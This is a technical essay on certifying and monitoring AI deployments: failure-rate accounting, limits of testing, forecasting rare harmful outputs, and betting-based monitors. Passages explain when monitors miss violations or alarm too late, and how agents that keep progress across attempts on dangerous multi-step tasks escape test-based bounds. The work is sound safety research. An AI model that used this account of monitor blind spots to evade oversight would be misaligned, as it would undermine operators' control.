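Suppose the model fails with probability 0.1 on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If two copies independently sample answers to the same prompt, the probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in a million obtained by squaring the average rate. An operator who has one copy check another's work has to use the 1 in 10,000 figure, which applies only if the check is as easy as the task.

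Two copies of a deterministic policy always do the same thing on the same input, so if the policy has the same average failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability that both fail is also 1 in 1,000. Sampling thus turns some large joint failures into smaller, more frequent ones. If 1,000 people copy the same prompt from a website and a sampling model fails on it with probability 1 percent, about ten of them get a bad response. If the model is instead deterministic and fails on 1 percent of prompts, either all 1,000 people get a bad response or none do.

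Regulators in other fields require a separate analysis of shared causes of failure. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, an applicant who multiplies failure probabilities must confirm that the failures are independent. The applicant has to look for errors in specification, design, installation and maintenance that could affect several systems at once. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. A fault in the shared weights is a single failure in this sense, even if an operator runs many copies of the policy to check each other.

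### Rates for comparison, totals for irreversible harm

A failure rate per episode allows fair comparisons between systems with different numbers of users. Suppose a small vendor's agent fails in 1 of 100,000 episodes and runs 1,000 episodes, while a large vendor's agent fails in 1 of 10 million and runs a million. The chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent for the small vendor and 9.5 percent for the large one, even though the large vendor's customers face a risk 100 times lower in each episode.

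A rate per episode is also a useful measure of harm that someone can undo or pay for. If an agent issues a wrong 50-dollar refund in 1 of 10,000 episodes, the average cost is half a cent per episode at any volume. The operator can compare that cost with the agent's benefits and set money aside for it.

This kind of accounting is inadequate when a single failure does permanent damage, for example when a model reveals how to make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody can take the instructions back once they are public, and a low failure rate does not help the people harmed. If the failure rate per episode stays constant, running ten times as many episodes also multiplies the expected number of such failures by ten. A limit on the whole deployment accounts for this growth.

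A limit on the total risk has the drawback that it depends on what counts as one deployment. If a company splits one deployment into ten products with separate certificates, each with a budget of 1 percent, the limit on the total rises to 10 percent. Aviation has the same problem. The FAA aims for no catastrophic failure on any airliner the standard covers, but in practice each applicant has to show this only for one aircraft type, so the permitted risks of the different types add up.

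Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of either kind at the time. They recommended that companies set such limits but use them mainly to decide what level of capability calls for stronger safeguards. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, and that a strict limit might tempt companies to produce low estimates.

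### Units in industrial safety

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, limits dangerous failures per demand or per hour, depending on how often a system has to act. The limit per demand applies to a system that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. According to a guide by the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, the lowest of the four safety levels allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 demands, and the highest fewer than one in 10,000. A system that has to act more often, or all the time, gets a limit per hour, which at the highest level is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

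The two scales agree at about one demand a year, because a year has 8,766 hours and 1 in 100 million per hour is therefore about 1 in 11,400 per year. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains how to get a limit per demand from the tolerable accident rate. If every failure of the safety system leads to an accident, the permitted failure probability is the tolerable accident rate divided by the demand rate. For example, if one accident in 10,000 years is tolerable and there is one demand every ten years, the system may fail in 1 of 1,000 demands.

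This calculation shows why a limit per demand designed for rare demands is unsuitable for a busy AI service. A filter that misses 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests would match the highest level in the table for rare demands. But if users send 10,000 such requests a day, the filter lets through one a day on average.

In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The figure originated with the Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or about one in 10 million flight hours. It later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which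 gave one in a billion for each. The limit therefore comes from dividing a fixed budget among kinds of failure instead of among episodes.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour reflects a goal for a whole deployment. The FAA does not expect a failure condition that meets this limit to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Littlewood and Strigini report that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, which corresponds to about 100 million flight hours. If a type had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of these failures in such a fleet would be about ten over the same period. The FAA stresses that the limit is not a target for accident rates and that meeting it is not enough to show compliance.

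| Field | Unit | Limit | Implied total at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, rare demands, highest level | Demand | 1 in 10,000 | One failure in 10,000 years at one demand a year |
| IEC 61508, continuous use, highest level | Hour | 1 in 100 million | One failure in 11,400 years |
| Aviation, each catastrophic failure condition | Flight hour | 1 in a billion | 10% chance in 30 years for 1,000 aircraft |
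| UK nuclear power, death of a member of the public | Plant and year | 1 in 10,000 | One in 10,000 years per plant |

The nuclear figure, which Koessler and colleagues cite, is the level above which the regulator considers the risk unacceptable. The risk is "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million per plant per year.

Failures per hour is a poor measure of safety for most AI agents. If faster chips let an agent do twice as many tasks per hour, its hourly failure rate doubles even though no task has become more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest a rate per flight, which is a rate per episode, for flight control because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing.

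### How far testing can go

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much trust a long run without failures can justify. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no knowledge of it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

So the chance of another equally long period without a failure is one half. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that the next billion hours will also be failure-free.

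Applied to episodes, the formula requires 99 million test episodes without a failure for a 99 percent chance that a million further episodes all go well. The earlier figure of 300 million is higher because it bounds the failure rate with 95 percent confidence, whereas Littlewood and Strigini average over the failure rates still possible after the test. Both calculations require a test far longer than the deployment.

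Earlier knowledge can shorten the test only if it is already nearly strong enough. In the simplest version of the model, an observer who initially gives the system even odds of surviving $b$ hours will, after a clean test of $t_0$ hours, give it even odds of surviving another $b+t_0$ hours. To reach even odds at a million hours with a 1,000-hour test, the observer must therefore start with even odds at 999,000 hours.

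A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If $n$ earlier products all met their safety targets and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten products that met their targets, the eleventh still has about an 8 percent chance of missing its own. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in important ways.

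Finding and fixing faults becomes slower as a program improves, because the frequent faults show up first. In one military system, the average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th and the 130th failure, but total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. No ordinary test would find such a fault, but an operator with 10,000 copies running day and night would meet it about twice a year.

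Industrial standards have not solved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top safety level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A clean test contains more information if the tester knows how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. For each query $x$, they estimate the probability $p(x)$ that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one such response to $n$ queries is then

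$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big).$$

A few queries with a high $p(x)$ often contribute most of this risk, and a small test will probably miss them. The method therefore estimates how high $p(x)$ will get as the number of queries grows:

1. Turn each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and for each one compute the share of queries that score at least as high.
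3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, $\ln(\text{share})=a\psi+b$.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$. The score there is the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk to two thirds of its size, so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for 100,000. (An engineer who programs this should derive the last step from the line, because the printed formula has the wrong sign for $b$.)

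Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For most tests, they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000.

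The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when it used 900 queries to predict 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Underestimates matter most for safety. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When the two methods used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries, the first was off by a factor of 20 on average and the simpler one by a factor of about 300.

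A forecast that is too low a third of the time can't replace a bound with 95 percent confidence, and Jones and colleagues want to add estimates of uncertainty. Developers can still use such a forecast to recognize that a model with no failures in testing will probably fail at scale, and to help direct a search for failures. When Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, they picked the better one 63 percent of the time, or 79 percent when the difference was more than a factor of 100. Always making the more common choice would have been right 54 percent of the time.

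The method assumes that users send the same mix of queries as the test set, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues expect it to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Their results give reason to doubt this, because the forecasts in the attack experiment tended to be too high, and the error grew the further ahead they forecast. Ten data points are also weak support for extending a fitted line by six orders of magnitude.

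### Campaigns that keep their progress

The formulas so far assume that every episode starts fresh, but an agent may keep files, passwords or accounts from one attempt to the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for a dangerous task that consists of several milestones in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone and counts its successes. In deployment, the agent makes many attempts, each one try at the next milestone.

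Their example uses published tests of two Gemini 1.0 models, which failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts an operator can allow while keeping the chance of completing the whole task at or below 1 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts by an analytic bound and 185 by a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is 10.

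The test record leaves room for a success probability of 8.8 percent at every milestone, because 40 tries would then all fail with probability 2.5 percent. If failures erase all progress, the agent has to pass four milestones in a row. Such a run can end at the fourth attempt or any later one, so within $B$ attempts there are $B-3$ possible places for it. By Boole's inequality, the chance of completing the task is at most

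$$(B-3)\cdot0.088^4,$$

which stays below 1 percent up to $B=169$. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, in a row or not. With the same success probabilities, the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is then over 99.9 percent.

The amount of testing needed also grows faster with the number of attempts when failures erase less progress. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, the evaluator needs about 1,200 clean responses if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if they erase none. Ten times as many attempts in deployment require 1.8 times as many tests in the first case and ten times as many in the second. With a halfway checkpoint that saves the first two milestones, the factor is about 3.2. An operator can therefore gain more from wiping an agent's files and revoking its access after each failure than from a great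 deal of extra testing.

All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of success at each milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this assumption. An agent that learns from its failures would violate it, and so might one that reaches a milestone in a better position than the evaluator prepared for it. The bound also requires that the agent have no route to the goal except through the milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from milestones were sometimes lower than the agent's true success rate on the whole task.

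A limit on the average chance of success at each milestone is not enough either. In their example, an agent has two attempts at a task with two milestones and keeps its progress between attempts. A hidden condition, such as an unpatched server, holds with probability $r$. If it holds, every attempt succeeds, and otherwise none does. Tests that each start with a new server would show a success rate of $r$ at both milestones, which suggests a probability of $r^2$ for the whole task, but the true probability is $r$. With $r=0.01$, the risk is 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent. A shared cause made at least one failure among 100 episodes less likely, but it makes harm more likely when the harm requires several successes.

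## Monitoring the certificate in use

Giacobbe and colleagues test a supermartingale certificate on live data to find out whether it still fits the real system. A single rise in the certificate's value does not prove that the certificate no longer fits, because it restricts only the expected change, and the value may rise by chance at any step. The monitor therefore has to collect evidence over many steps.

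### Betting against the certificate

The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each step, it turns the change in the certificate's value into a score $W$, which is positive if the value rose more, or fell less, than the certificate requires on average. The score is scaled so that it never drops below −1. Before seeing the score, the monitor chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Its wealth then changes by the factor

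$$1+\lambda W.$$

While the certificate's condition holds, the expected score is at most zero, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale for any choice of stakes. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta$, however long the monitor runs. With $\delta=0.05$, the alarm level is 20 and the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

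### The robot on the hill

In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot starts at distance 10 from its target and stops once it is within distance 1. At each step it either moves 0.01 closer or slips back 0.01. The certified slip rate is 1/4, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The distance is the certificate, which here proves that the robot almost surely arrives. A monitor for a barrier function works the same way.

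To get the score, the monitor adds 0.005 to the change in distance and divides by 0.02. A slip scores $+3/4$ and a forward step $-1/4$. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875. At the certified slip rate the average factor is exactly 1:

$$\tfrac14\cdot1.375+\tfrac34\cdot0.875=1.$$

Suppose a slope raises the slip rate to one half. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by $\tfrac12\ln1.375+\tfrac12\ln0.875\approx0.092$ per step on average and reaches $\ln20\approx3.0$ after about 32 steps.

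The simulated robot took longer to trigger an alarm. The median delay after it entered the slope was between 441 and 670 observations, depending on the monitor's strategy. The slip rate rose gradually towards the middle of the slope and peaked below one half in some settings, and the monitor had to learn its stakes. An alarm did not necessarily mean that the robot was failing. In the mildest setting it still approached its target on average, though at the steepest point its progress was a quarter slower than certified.

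### Choosing the stake

A fixed stake of one half misses small violations. If the robot slips in 29 percent of its steps, the certificate's condition fails, yet the wealth tends to shrink because the frequent small losses outweigh the gains. A stake of one tenth would detect this slip rate in about 1,000 steps, but at a slip rate of one half it would need about 127 steps, compared with 32 for a stake of one half.

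Giacobbe and colleagues therefore compute each stake from past scores. Their log-return strategy uses the stake that would have made the wealth grow fastest on those scores. Their moment strategy approximates this with less computation, using only the sum of the scores and the sum of their squares. Either strategy can weight all past scores equally, or give more weight to recent scores or to scores from states near the present one. A badly chosen stake delays detection but can't cause more false alarms than $\delta$ allows, because the monitor sets the stake before the score is known.

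The monitor can also lose wealth before a violation begins. The robot needs about 600 steps to reach the foot of the slope, and in that time a fixed stake of one half would typically shrink the wealth to less than 5 millionths of its initial value. Detection would then take about 166 steps instead of 32. To avoid this, the monitor keeps some wealth in reserve and moves part of the reserve into a new account every 256 observations. In most of the tests, the accounts' shares shrink on the same schedule as the allowances for an unlimited number of episodes. The tenth account gets 1/110 of the initial wealth, so it would need about 83 steps to trigger an alarm by itself.

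### Detection results

The tests covered artificial processes, three control systems, and 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates, with 50 runs per setting and $\delta=0.05$. The table shows how many of the 50 runs led to an alarm in each of six of the control settings. It also gives the median delay, measured in observations, for settings where at least half of the runs led to an alarm.

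| Change to the system | Observations with a violation | Equal weights | Recent scores favoured | Nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts in 45% of steps | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
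| Linear controller, feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the certificate's condition failed at some temperatures but held on average over the run. A monitor that weights all scores equally therefore has little basis for betting, while one that favours nearby states can limit its bets to temperatures where earlier scores were high. Across all the disturbed control settings, the strategy that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 83.8 percent of runs, compared with about 29 percent for the other two.

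No monitoring strategy was best in every case. When a violation was temporary, only a monitor that gave more weight to recent scores, with a suitable time scale, detected it in more than half of the runs.

For the neural controllers, the strategy of favouring nearby states raised alarms in 43.1 percent of runs, while the other strategies raised them in about 11 percent. These figures are harder to interpret because Giacobbe and colleagues could not determine exactly how many runs contained a violation. They also made the runs longer by cutting the systems' average movement per step to a twentieth. At the original speed, a monitor would have had less time to collect evidence.

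### What silence leaves open

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed violations. A monitor that always stakes zero meets it because it never raises an alarm. When the controller's feedback was 5 percent weaker, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet every monitor failed to raise an alarm in more than half of the runs.

Giacobbe and colleagues do prove a limit on the delay for persistent violations. If the expected score stays at or above $m$, all scores are at most 1, and the monitor puts its whole initial wealth on a constant stake of $m/2$, it raises an alarm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ within

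$$\frac{8}{m^2}\ln\frac1{\delta\gamma}$$

steps. With $\delta=\gamma=0.05$, that is about 770 steps for a slip rate of one half, where $m=0.25$. For a slip rate of 30 percent, $m$ is 0.05 and the limit is about 19,000 steps. A violation half as large takes four times as long.

With a cautious score, the monitor can miss a violation completely. Suppose the engineer knows only that the certificate requires the distance not to rise on average. The monitor then has to compare each change with zero instead of −0.005. At a slip rate of one half, the distance stays constant on average, so the expected score is zero and no stake can make the wealth grow in expectation.

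Harm can also occur before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. Each slip multiplies the hill monitor's wealth by at most 1.75, so even consecutive slips can't trigger an alarm before the sixth. If the second slip takes the robot over a ledge, the alarm comes too late. A monitor has more time when the danger builds gradually. For the walker above the cliff, a monitor whose wealth follows $V(x)/V(10)$ reaches 20 once the walker is two steps from the edge, so every fall comes after an alarm.

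The 5 percent limit also holds only for a single monitor that nobody restarts. An operator who restarts it every month has up to a 46 percent chance of a false alarm in a year if the months are independent. If 1,000 robots each have a monitor, keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent requires waiting until a monitor's wealth reaches 20,000, which takes about 107 steps in the example instead of 32.

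### Monitoring a language-model agent

A monitor of this kind needs a numerical certificate over states it can observe, a stated limit on the certificate's expected change, and a bound on how far its value can fall in one step. Such a certificate rarely exists for an agent that works through free-form text. Baheri and Wei's shield comes close to providing one. It assigns a worst-case risk to every combination of facts and number of remaining calls, and this risk never rises on average if their assumptions hold. In their file-system test, though, the certified risk was zero, so its value would not have changed until harm occurred.

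#### Testing the model of the tools

The operator can test whether tool outcomes still fit the certified ranges of probabilities. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) construct betting monitors for such ranges. They prove that, for any valid monitor of models with such ranges, there is a betting monitor that raises its alarm at least as early.

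What a monitor can detect depends on what it observes. In one example, a robot on a line should complete its intended move with a probability between 65 and 85 percent. Wind raises the true probability to 95 percent for moves to the right and lowers it to 55 percent for moves to the left. If the robot moves both ways equally often, the average is 75 percent, and a monitor that observes only how probable each outcome was under the model can never detect the wind. The same could happen if an agent's delete calls failed more often than certified and its read calls less often.

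When the robot mostly moved left, a monitor that used the robot's position raised an alarm after about 350 steps, while one that learned each transition separately took about 2,100. In a larger set of tests, three monitor designs failed to raise an alarm in 5.0, 15.8 and 21.5 percent of the runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised one.

#### Testing an assumed failure rate

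If there is no model of the tools either, the operator can test the failure rate that the certificate assumes. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, multiply the wealth after each episode by

$$1+\lambda(z-\varepsilon),$$

where $z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the assumed rate. The method needs no access to the model's weights and no assumption about how conditions change, but someone has to establish after each episode whether it failed.

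Suppose the certificate assumes 1 failure in 1,000 episodes. A stake of 1 roughly doubles the wealth after a failure and reduces it by a thousandth after a success. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000, the alarm comes after about 7,700 episodes, including about 15 failures. If the assumed rate is 1 in a million and the true rate is twice that, the alarm also comes after about 15 failures, but they are spread over 7.7 million episodes. The test therefore suits failures such as wrong refunds better than failures that cause irreversible harm. If a certificate limits the chance of any failure in the whole deployment to 1 percent, the operator should treat the first failure as an alarm.

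The judge that counts the failures can change too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Changes in the product cannot affect these scores, so a shift in them points to the judge. When the judge model was replaced with a new version, this method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on a rolling window, gave false alarms in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge whenever alarms on the fixed set and on the product's scores come close together, so it can hide a real decline in the product that happens at the same time. Pooling all topics also hid a mild decline in one of them, which separate monitors for each topic detected.

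#### Stopping a single episode

Other monitors look for signs of failure within one episode. They can stop that episode, but they don't test the certificate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a verifier's safety score falls below a threshold, set using labelled examples from the same distribution as the deployment. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all harmful responses. With a general verifier, it caught less than 80 percent of unsafe conversations in another dataset. The paper also compared the monitor with the sequential test from *E-valuator* (2025), which caught more of the wrong answers to mathematics problems, but much later in the text.

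In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of three language models to predict when a response would fall into an endless repetition, and measured whether the alarms came before the repetition began. For two models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition. For the third, it came afterwards. The usual accuracy measures did not show this difference, and even a rule that fires only when the response reaches its length limit scored almost perfectly on them.

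### Changes that end a certificate without an alarm

Some changes end a certificate's validity immediately, whether or not a monitor ever finds evidence against it.

| Change | What the certificate no longer covers |
|---|---|
| New weights, including rounded ones | The action probabilities that the issuer checked or sampled |
| New temperature or token limits | The same probabilities, even though the weights are unchanged |
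| New system prompt | The responses to every user prompt in the test |
| New or altered tools | The outcomes and outcome probabilities of each call |
| New user population | Any average over the old mix of prompts |

If its assumptions hold, a shield's bound remains valid after the first three changes, but not after the policy gets new tools. A monitor may fail to raise an alarm after any of the five changes, for example because the new policy is worse only in situations that have not come up yet.

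The operator can catch most of these changes without statistics by comparing the configuration at the start of each episode with the one on the certificate. Banerjee and Raju list items worth recording, including the model version, decoding settings, tool access, retrieval sources and computing budget. If another company hosts the model, the certificate should also require notice of every update, since an update may not change the version name.

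No version number marks a change in the user population, but the operator can monitor the mix of prompts. Suppose a risky type made up 1 percent of the prompts used for certification, and the certificate allows its share to rise to 10 percent. The operator can run Timans and colleagues' test on that share, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the share rises to 20 percent, the test with a well-chosen stake raises an alarm after about 67 prompts, without waiting for a failure. The test can't detect a shift towards more dangerous prompts within the same type.

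### Decisions to make before release

The certificate should specify who stops the system after an alarm, and how quickly. If an alarm only leads people to argue about whether it is false, the system keeps running at an unknown risk in the meantime. Schirmer and colleagues mention milder responses, such as a stronger verifier or human review, which are reasonable for a single suspicious response. But an alarm against the certificate itself concerns every episode that relies on it. The operator also has to make sure that stopping is safe.

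After an alarm, the operator should treat the old certificate's risk budget as used up and give any new certificate a share that was set aside before release. Suppose a deployment has a budget of 1 percent for a million episodes, and an alarm comes after 400,000. At the certified failure rate, 0.6 percent would be left. But if the true rate was ten times the certified one from the start, those episodes have already used about 4 percent.

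Recertification is due before any change in the table takes effect, after an alarm, and when the certified number of episodes runs out. After an alarm, the issuer needs fresh data for the new bound, because the results determined when the old data ended.
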